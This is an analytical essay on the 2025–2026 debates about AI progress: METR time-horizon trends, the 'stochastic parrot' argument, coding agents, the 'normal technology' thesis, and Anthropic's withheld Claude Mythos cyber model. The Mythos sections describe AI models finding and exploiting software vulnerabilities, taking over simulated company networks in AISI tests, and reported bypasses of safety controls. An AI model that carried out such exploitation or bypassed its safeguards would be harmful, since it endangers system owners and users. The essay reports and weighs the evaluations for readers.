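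The largest change came on November 10, 2026. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

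A forecaster who is that surprised should change their forecast a lot if the number is right, but METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also scolded people who had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

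Kokotajlo and Lifland do well on the check for movement in both directions. They lengthened their timelines in 2025, shortened them in 2026 and published their reasons. They wanted the companies slowed down throughout, which is consistent because they thought the danger was serious on either timeline.

### Did progress stall?

New models soon cast doubt on the forecasts of a plateau. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, about twice GPT-5's. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14.5 hours, though METR had so few tasks of that length that the figure was very uncertain.

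METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, the 27 hours can't be compared exactly with earlier results. Still, the figure would have been about 7 hours if the seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025 had continued, and it would have stayed near 2 hours if models had stalled after GPT-5.

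On an S-curve like Karpf's, percentage growth slows as a quantity approaches its ceiling. Halfway up, it is half the early rate, so doubling takes longer and longer. METR's doubling time has instead fallen from seven months to 3.6. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is the same pace, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. A plateau may still come, but METR's data showed no sign of one by November 2026.

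Statisticians have found faults in the chart, but none that support the forecast of a stall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easy range mainly in 2024, so some of that year's acceleration may be an illusion, but GPT-5 was already beyond it. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could make any one horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a result of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

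The skeptics have a better case on reliability, since few employers would be satisfied with a worker who fails half the time. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only 63 minutes at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to both figures gives a slope *b* of about 0.53, which implies 95% success only on tasks that take a person about three minutes. Fithian's result suggests that the curve is less trustworthy at that end.

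Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that leading models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes. The gap is probably smaller than he estimated, because he derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of capabilities, while METR's 27 hours is for 50% success. If success rates fall with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, a model with METR's 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about two hours at 80% success, roughly ten times OpenAI's figure. Even a tenfold gap would mean that the benchmark greatly overstates how much real work a model can do unaided.

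Models also fell short in other tests of less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

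Newport was right that companies had turned to post-training and that it works best on particular kinds of task, but wrong to expect only incremental gains from it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures began rising faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Most of its evidence, however, comes from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

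### What the claimants have revised

Marcus has revised his opinion of what the systems can do. He thought GPT-5 proved that the field should move on, but he later called the 2026 Riemann proof amazing and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 impressive. He has kept his claim about scaling alone. The newer models are hardly a test of that claim, because their makers also rely on reinforcement learning and outside tools.

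By September 2026, Newport was treating coding agents as a common tool for programmers, which was a bigger change than the incremental improvements he had forecast. But the change of mind he announced that month was about regulation, not his forecast.

Karpf's prediction about the argument came true at once when the Center for AI Safety, which does not promote the industry, called GPT-4 "the better point of comparison", but his S-curve needs revising. Sacks's post has held up only in part. Models from two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, led Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, so no single company had left the others behind. But he had also cited the absence of self-improvement, and METR's estimate that AI is now speeding up AI research at Anthropic is evidence against him. He had allowed in August 2025 that the situation could change, and on self-improvement it has.

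## Coding agents and the dispute over "just predicting the next word"

In the months after GPT-5's launch, many programmers began giving whole tasks to coding agents, which write software, run it and correct their own mistakes. This was awkward for anyone who had dismissed language models as just predicting the next word. Early in 2026, writers argued publicly over whether that phrase had led the political left to misjudge AI.

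### The octopus and the bear

The phrase is a popular version of a careful argument about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) objected to claims that models such as GPT-2 understood language. They defined meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions (E) and the intentions people use them to convey (I). For example, "Open the window!" is an expression, and the intention behind it concerns a real window. A model that learns only by predicting text is given expressions without the intentions behind them. They concluded that such a model "cannot in principle" learn how the two are connected, however much text it is trained on.

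In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It manages small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, the model produced, "You're not going to get away with this!"

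In a second example, Bender and Koller imagined a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They thought it would be absurd to expect this model to work out a program's output. They admitted that the test was unfair, but said this was their point, because the text of a program does not include its effects.

The 2021 stochastic parrots paper relied on this argument in one section. Most of the paper was about other problems, such as the energy large models use, the prejudices in their training text and how easily fluent writing misleads people. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, observes that the title became a meme and people kept using it after the narrower claims no longer held.

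### From meaning to performance

Strictly speaking, the argument about meaning implies nothing about what models can do. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, a system that learns only from text lacks it even if its answers are perfect. Bender and Koller accepted this in the case of translation. Some systems were learning to translate without any examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. They deserve credit for saying so in advance, though it also meant they already had an explanation if models succeeded at one of the hardest language tasks of the time.

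But they also made forecasts. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", without specifying how sensitive, and gave the catapult and the bear as examples of where it would fail. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges replies that language models can now explain how to build a catapult, and cites an early version of GPT-4 that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. OpenAI had probably trained that model on more than text prediction, so it isn't a clean test of the theory. Still, it is hard to maintain that a chatbot could offer no advice to someone facing a bear with only sticks.

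Popular versions of the argument kept its prediction but left out the philosophy. TIME's profile of Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, summarizes the paper as saying that systems like ChatGPT are little more than "high-powered autocomplete tools". The novelist Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". *The Nation* based a prediction on a claim about the nature of knowledge, writing that AI knows things only as a calculator does, "which is why it cannot be counted on" to learn as people do.

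Bender sometimes did the same. In a November 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers (reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). She may have meant only that nothing in the model checks whether its answers are true, but the comparison also wrongly implies that models are right only as often as random guesses. Someone guessing at random would pass twenty yes-or-no checks about once in a million attempts. Language models were already writing programs that routinely passed such checks.

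### Why agents succeeded at programming first

A coding agent is a language model connected to ordinary software tools. The model writes code, the tools run it, and any error message goes back to the model as more text. The model then revises the code, and this repeats until the program works or the agent stops. Early in 2025, a programmer quoted in Fortune (2025) was using such tools for "throwaway weekend projects" and barely touching his keyboard. By the end of the year, professionals were using agents for much of their daily work.

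In *I need to eat (some of) my words*, the skeptic Artanis says he was wrong about coding agents. He had called AI a bubble because small errors multiply. If each step of a job is 99% reliable, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. He now says that coding is different because a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, catches many mistakes. If such checks catch 99 out of every 100 errors and the agent fixes each one caught, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time.

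This is a good example of updating. Artanis had given a reason for his doubt, and he identified the part of it that failed. He kept the rest of his case because many kinds of work have nothing like a compiler.

The checks also matter to the argument about meaning. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, but they listed kinds of training data from which a system might learn some meaning. Gyges points out that developers have since added most of them.

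| What Bender and Koller said might supply some meaning | What developers now use |
|---|---|
| Tests that pair a program with its correct output | Reinforcement learning in which a checker runs the model's code |
| Text paired with photographs | Training on images and text together |
| Conversations marked for whether they succeeded | Human ratings of a chatbot's answers |

By its own standard, the 2020 paper's conclusion does not cover today's leading models. Defenders of the paper can reply that running code teaches a model what Java does but not what "coconut" refers to, and that Bender and Koller conceded only "partial grounding". This reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute one of degree, which the paper's "in principle" claim was supposed to rule out.

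### The left and AI

Dan Kagan-Kans started the dispute of early 2026 with an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer. *The left is missing out on AI* accuses left-wing intellectuals of treating the autocomplete description as settling what AI can do. Kagan-Kans thought this might have been defensible in 2023, "when chatbots were more toy than tool". He compared it to an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide cannot matter much because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. In both cases, he wrote, people wrongly infer that the effect must be small because the mechanism sounds modest.

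Kelsey Piper made a similar complaint in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She was criticizing Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. Piper had Claude find and install the original GPT-2, which only continues text. This took five minutes, while in another window Claude was modifying a video game she liked. When she asked GPT-2 who was president in 1880, it produced a muddled sentence about a president who resigned and was then elected to Congress. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message and got the game working by fixing the code.

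Piper's experiment does not show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Claude comes from later training, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and older. One reader objected that every language model is a next-word predictor at every stage. That is true of how a model produces its output, but "predicting" is misleading once reinforcement learning has trained the model to get tasks right. Piper's game example is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any theory of how Claude works. She added that readers could accept all this without becoming AI enthusiasts or expecting AI to transform employment.

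The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* by listing political successes: campaigns that had stopped data centers, state bills to regulate AI, and the 2023 strikes in which actors and screenwriters demanded limits on its use. Kagan-Kans was mainly asking whether left-wing writers were right about the technology, while Merchant was asking whether the left was persuading people to oppose it, so both could be correct. Merchant himself said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and he agreed that it could write code.

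Gita Jackson defended the older view in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, insisting that language models are still "fancy pattern-matching machines" and that repeating a simple calculation billions of times does not make it less simple. As evidence, Jackson wrote that AI often fails to count the letter R in "strawberry". This was a famous failure of earlier chatbots, which process words in chunks rather than letter by letter, but by 2026 it was weak evidence about the best models. Jackson's main objection, which does not depend on this example, concerns who benefits from AI. People who write for a living had seen their industry shrink while AI companies raised billions.

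Catherine Bracy, who leads the advocacy group TechEquity, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though she expected this to surprise her colleagues. In *The Critics are Right*, she confirmed from inside the movement that dismissal of AI was "widespread". She called it a political liability because a movement can't build a program around a technology it has declared unimportant. She wrote that "it doesn't really matter", at least politically, whether AI is as powerful as its makers say. Her advice may be good, but by her own account it rests on what will win support. Colleagues who follow it for that reason will have adopted a more accurate view of AI for the sake of their coalition.

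### Did loyalty keep the argument alive?

Kagan-Kans offers three kinds of evidence that left-wing opinion about AI sustains itself. The first is a set of quotations from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*, all saying that models only predict, rearrange or match patterns. Four chosen quotations show that the idea is respectable in these circles, but not how common it is or why people believe it. *N+1* is the most useful of the four because it also forecast, in the fall of 2025, that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within weeks.

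The second kind of evidence is hostility toward people who take AI seriously. When Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, said he would post less on the social network Bluesky because the subject was "really fraught" there, a left-wing journalist suggested chasing him "off the goddamn earth too". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at the University of Cambridge, said that critics regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. These incidents suggest that people who disagree are penalized socially, as the coalition explanation requires, but they don't show that anyone changed or hid an opinion to avoid this.

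Kagan-Kans also argues that researchers who expect fast progress tend to leave universities for companies, which have the computing power they need. Those who remain are more skeptical on average, and left-wing readers listen mainly to them. This may well be true, but it is an alternative to the coalition explanation, because this sorting would make academic opinion more skeptical even if every researcher judged the evidence honestly and nobody changed position.

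He finds it absurd that left-wing critics say both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat mocks a similar combination from the right. But the two claims are compatible, because an employer can replace good workers with a bad product. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes opens an interview with Merchant by asking about a technology that can transform society without working especially well. The claims conflict only if a critic also expects the replacement to last in competitive markets, where firms that rely on a useless tool should eventually lose customers.

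Merchant's examples count against the idea that the left invented its labor arguments to replace failed ones about capability. Actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, well before coding agents were in wide use. The polls are harder to interpret. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about AI and only 35% were excited. But Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes the dislike as spanning parties and generations, so the left can't be responsible for all of it, and Merchant partly blames AI executives who keep promising to automate everyone's job. The public also does not seem to think that AI is fake. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses had a net trust rating of −41. People who fear for their jobs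 mostly assume that the technology works, which supports Kagan-Kans's factual claims as well as Merchant's political argument.

### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not changed her position. In a February 10 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) presented the octopus thought experiment again and told her audience that AI was everywhere "not because of tech advances" but because of enormous investment. In her encyclopedia article, she writes that today's chatbots, like ELIZA in 1966, are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form". She also describes the human ratings that developers use to tune chatbots as hidden and badly paid labor, which they often are. She does not discuss whether the ratings give a model information beyond form, although her 2020 paper had suggested that records of successful conversations might.

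Her claim about investment is the weakest part of this. Money explains why companies advertise AI so heavily, but not how Claude repaired Piper's game. Bender also gave tactical advice in the lecture. Under the heading "Don't hold space for 'AI' that might work elsewhere", she noted that chatbots are harder to criticize "with one’s full chest" when they share a name with useful models of protein folding. She has a serious independent reason to separate the two, since they are different technologies. But here she openly considers how a concession would affect the campaign, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of coalition maintenance in the dispute.

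In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio tried to defend her work while admitting that agents had improved. He described agents as flocks of parrots whose mistakes pile up unseen. In one of his examples, a town's new scheduling program sends garbage collection requests to a file that it deletes every night. He warned critics against adding "and it doesn't even work!" to their objections, because nobody would need to oppose a useless technology when they could wait for it to fail.

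Bender criticized Salvaggio on Bluesky after he said he was stepping back from the parrot metaphor for agents, partly because people stopped listening when they heard it. He reproduces their exchange in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*. Bender connected the hostility toward the metaphor with misogyny and asked him to examine the privilege that let him walk away from it. A week later she wrote that she had at first given up on his article after its opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing." She also asked fair questions, such as which systems he meant and how he was measuring the advance, and said that anyone was free to use any metaphor. Still, Salvaggio lost her good opinion, even though he was defending her and had conceded only that the products had improved.

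He insists that serious critics never relied on AI being useless, so they had no goalposts to move. That is true of much work on bias, labor and energy, but less true of the Magic 8 Ball comparison. Mitchell, another co-author of the parrots paper, has described its purpose more narrowly. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that “stochastic parrot” names the logical error of inferring intelligence from fluent language. Read this way, the phrase is a warning about how people judge machines and sets no limit on what the machines can do.

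### From "it does not work" to "it will spread slowly"

Other skeptics accept that AI works but doubt that it will change the economy quickly, because they expect its diffusion, or spread into actual use, to be slow. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and used "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its near future and recommend how to treat it.

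Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change how they work. Each stage takes time, so a better model does not immediately produce a better product or a more productive firm. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the use of AI in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind its capabilities, partly because of regulation.

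Programming was a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it has few barriers to adoption and programmers adopted agents fast. They responded in June with *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), which describes a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which somebody has to decide what to build, write it, and then deliver it to users and take responsibility for it. AI speeds up the writing, but they argue that better models alone will not remove the limits on deciding and delivering.

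A simple formula shows why much faster coding need not mean much more finished software:

output compared with before = 1 ÷ [(1 − c) + c ÷ s]

Here *c* is the share of the work that consists of writing code, and *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If writing code is 36% of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, output rises by only about 30%. Even a machine that wrote code instantly would raise output by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. But if AI also made the other work twice as fast, output would more than double. The argument therefore depends on whether agents will learn to help with deciding and delivering, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt and the AI companies expect.

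One of Piper's readers had asked, if AI was so good at writing software, "where is the flood of software?" The sandwich suggests that faster coding does not bring a flood of finished products while people still have to decide what to build and then deliver it. A count of new releases would also miss some of the benefit, such as Piper's modified game, which was useful to her.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their theory of slow diffusion before agents were in wide use, so they did not invent it to explain away the agents' success. Their emphasis has changed, however. According to a summary of their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they renamed their newsletter and moved away from debunking short-term hype. They also found it "strange", according to the summary, that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5, since one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is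 heading. Many skeptics would have welcomed the support they turned down. In February 2026 they joined in proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability was lagging (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The proposal accepts that agents have succeeded and gives skeptics something to measure besides failures.

Writers who said in 2025 that models could not do useful work would be making a new argument if they turned to slow diffusion, and they should first make an admission to readers like Artanis's. The theory is tempting because progress in the laboratory can hardly count against it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that the framework holds even if AI begins to improve itself, and that it will not need revising in the foreseeable future. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that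 the theory seems to allow for something like AGI within a few decades, in which case "normal" is the wrong word.

Evidence from the economy could still refute the sandwich. Mass layoffs of programmers, or software releases that grew as fast as coding activity, would count heavily against it. The 2025 essay also predicted how well AI would do at forecasting and persuasion. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* disputes those predictions but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035.

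## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld as too dangerous

The skill with code that made agents useful to programmers also helps in finding security flaws. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at this that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

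Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release this model to the public, but said it eventually wanted to release models of the same class, once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

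Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". The programmer Simon Willison was calmer, and wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

The decision to withhold Mythos reminded many skeptics of GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of that model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode became a standard example of a false alarm. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic, and he summed up their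 routine as "scare, hype, release".

The precedent is a reason to be cautious about these people's warnings, but it is weak evidence about Mythos. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had found specific bugs, which the software's owners could check, whereas OpenAI in 2019 was guessing what strangers would do with fluent text.

### The skeptics' case

At first, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He soon became harsher, writing in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played". His first reason was that a test had turned off sandboxing, which normally confines a program so that a break-in cannot spread, and this made the model's job much easier than a real attack.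 He also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions. Finally, he thought Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

He wanted regulation in both essays. In the first, he quoted a friend's argument that outsiders can't tell real concern from marketing, and so need a government to do it for them. This is a good argument, but it holds whether or not Mythos was dangerous, so the model's abilities can't count as support for it.

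Newport's main point in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* was that AI models could already find and exploit vulnerabilities. He noted that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities in a 2024 study, and that Anthropic had reported more than 500 new ones found by its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a well-known security benchmark Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%, which he called "solid incremental progress". But a 16-point gain near the top of a scale can be large, and here it meant that Mythos failed about half as often as Opus. On another Anthropic test, using flaws in Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working attacks and Opus produced two. Marcus's objection about sandboxing applies to that test, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models.

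On April 9, LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (NewsX, 2026).

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie were more specific about what they didn't know in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, across 198 cases. It had not disclosed how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms, and Schneier and Lie compared the announcement to a "highlight reel". They also thought Mythos would be weaker on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices, unless an attacker who knew the field guided it. They wanted independent audits and published performance figures, and added, "None of this is an indictment of Anthropic."

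### The small-model experiment

The evidence that skeptics cited most came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort took two of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the bug in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The OpenBSD bug was harder. One model recovered the full explanation, a second recovered part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

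Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread, objected that this was like handing someone a needle with two pieces of straw, when Mythos had searched the haystack. AISLE's prompts also often included hints. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit such bugs on their own, and his report described the results as an upper bound. The Decoder was less careful and announced in its headline that the myth of Claude Mythos was crumbling. When Semgrep, another security company, gave leading models the whole files and simply asked for vulnerabilities, none correctly identified either bug.

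Fort answered that cheap models don't need to know where to look, because a company can afford to run them on everything. He compared them to a thousand adequate detectives, who together would find more than a single brilliant detective could by guessing where to search.

The weakness of this plan is false alarms. After a critic raised the question, Fort gave six of the models both the broken FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They flagged the broken code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious bug. If cheap models flag all ten and 1% of the rest, engineers must sort through about 100 false alarms. At the two-thirds rate in Fort's test, they would face more than 6,600. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, since a repaired function still looks much like the broken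 one. But the models are useful only if something else can discard their false alarms with little effort.

Fort agreed, and argued that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE's record lends this some support. It had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. But AISLE had used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is much stronger evidence that a good system helps a great deal than that small models are enough.

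The experiment also seemed to have more support than it did. Newport reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face had tested Anthropic's bugs on small models, then listed Fort's experiment as a further finding. A commenter pointed out that the executive had only been quoting Fort. Newport next cited a similar remark by Schneier, whose essay with Lie also cites AISLE. LeCun's post was a reply to AISLE. A result that is three times as likely if Mythos is ordinary as if it is exceptional should raise an undecided reader's confidence that Mythos is ordinary from 50% to 75%. A reader who mistakes it for three separate results will arrive at 96%.

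### What outsiders measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main one, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos was the first model to complete the takeover. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The table adds results for a later version of the model, as well as results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence in June.

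| Measurement | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: expert-level hacking puzzles | 73% solved | No model could solve one before April 2025 |
| AISI: company network taken over | 3 of 10 attempts; later version, 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| AISI: second simulated network | Not completed; later version, 3 of 10 | No other model completed it |
| Mozilla: Firefox vulnerabilities found | 271 | Opus 4.6: 22 |
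| Epoch AI: combined index of security tests | About 7 months ahead of trend | GPT-5.5: about 3 months ahead |
| Maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool | One vulnerability, of low severity | Other AI tools had already searched the code |

AISI's results count against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, since Anthropic did not design these tests. The results also don't support Friedman's fear that any criminal could use Mythos to hack any major infrastructure system. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

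Some skeptics argued that GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was just as good and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to an early version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used and which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. On AISI's first network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. That difference could easily be luck, but Epoch AI also found large gaps between the models on newer tests of writing exploits.

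Mozilla published the most concrete figures. *The zero-days are numbered* announced that one Firefox release contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. A reader of Schneier's blog checked the release notes and counted only three bugs credited to Claude. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explained that Mozilla groups bugs found internally into a few large entries. Of the 271 vulnerabilities, 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

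One high-severity bug is usually not enough to break into Firefox, because an attacker has to combine several to get through its layers of protection. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the new model's contribution, because in between Mozilla had built software that made the model test each suspected bug by running code. Mozilla credited both this system and the better models, which is close to what Fort had argued.

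Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had just given its partners a large amount of free use of the model to search for flaws, which could also explain the rise. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools. But he and the internet company Cloudflare both reported few false alarms, which partly answers Schneier and Lie's question.

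Schneier came closest to changing his mind in public. In mid-April he and Lie thought it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were, and Schneier named the kind of evidence he lacked. Twelve days later, after some of that evidence had arrived, his *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) called Mozilla's figure "an extraordinary number" and agreed that the technology favored defenders, provided they could get fixes to users quickly.

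### Release, ban and restoration

On June 9 Anthropic introduced two successors. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went to all users and Claude Mythos 5 only to the partners. Marcus took the launch as proof that he had been right. He wrote that the world had not ended and that two months later Mythos was "no longer too dangerous to release".

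Neither point is strong. The public did not have Mythos Preview during those two months, so the absence of disaster is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had. Anthropic had also announced in April that it meant to release similar models with safeguards. The general public got Fable, although Marcus wrote that anyone could now use Mythos for the right price. He had better grounds for asking whether two months was long enough to make the safeguards work.

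On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreigner access to the Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. The government relaxed the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

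During the dispute, Anthropic argued that other capable models could have found and exploited the flaw that prompted the order. AISLE had said something similar about Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic was discussing a single flaw, so it did not contradict its earlier claims. But when it wanted the ban lifted, it played down how exceptional its models were, after emphasizing this when announcing a new model.

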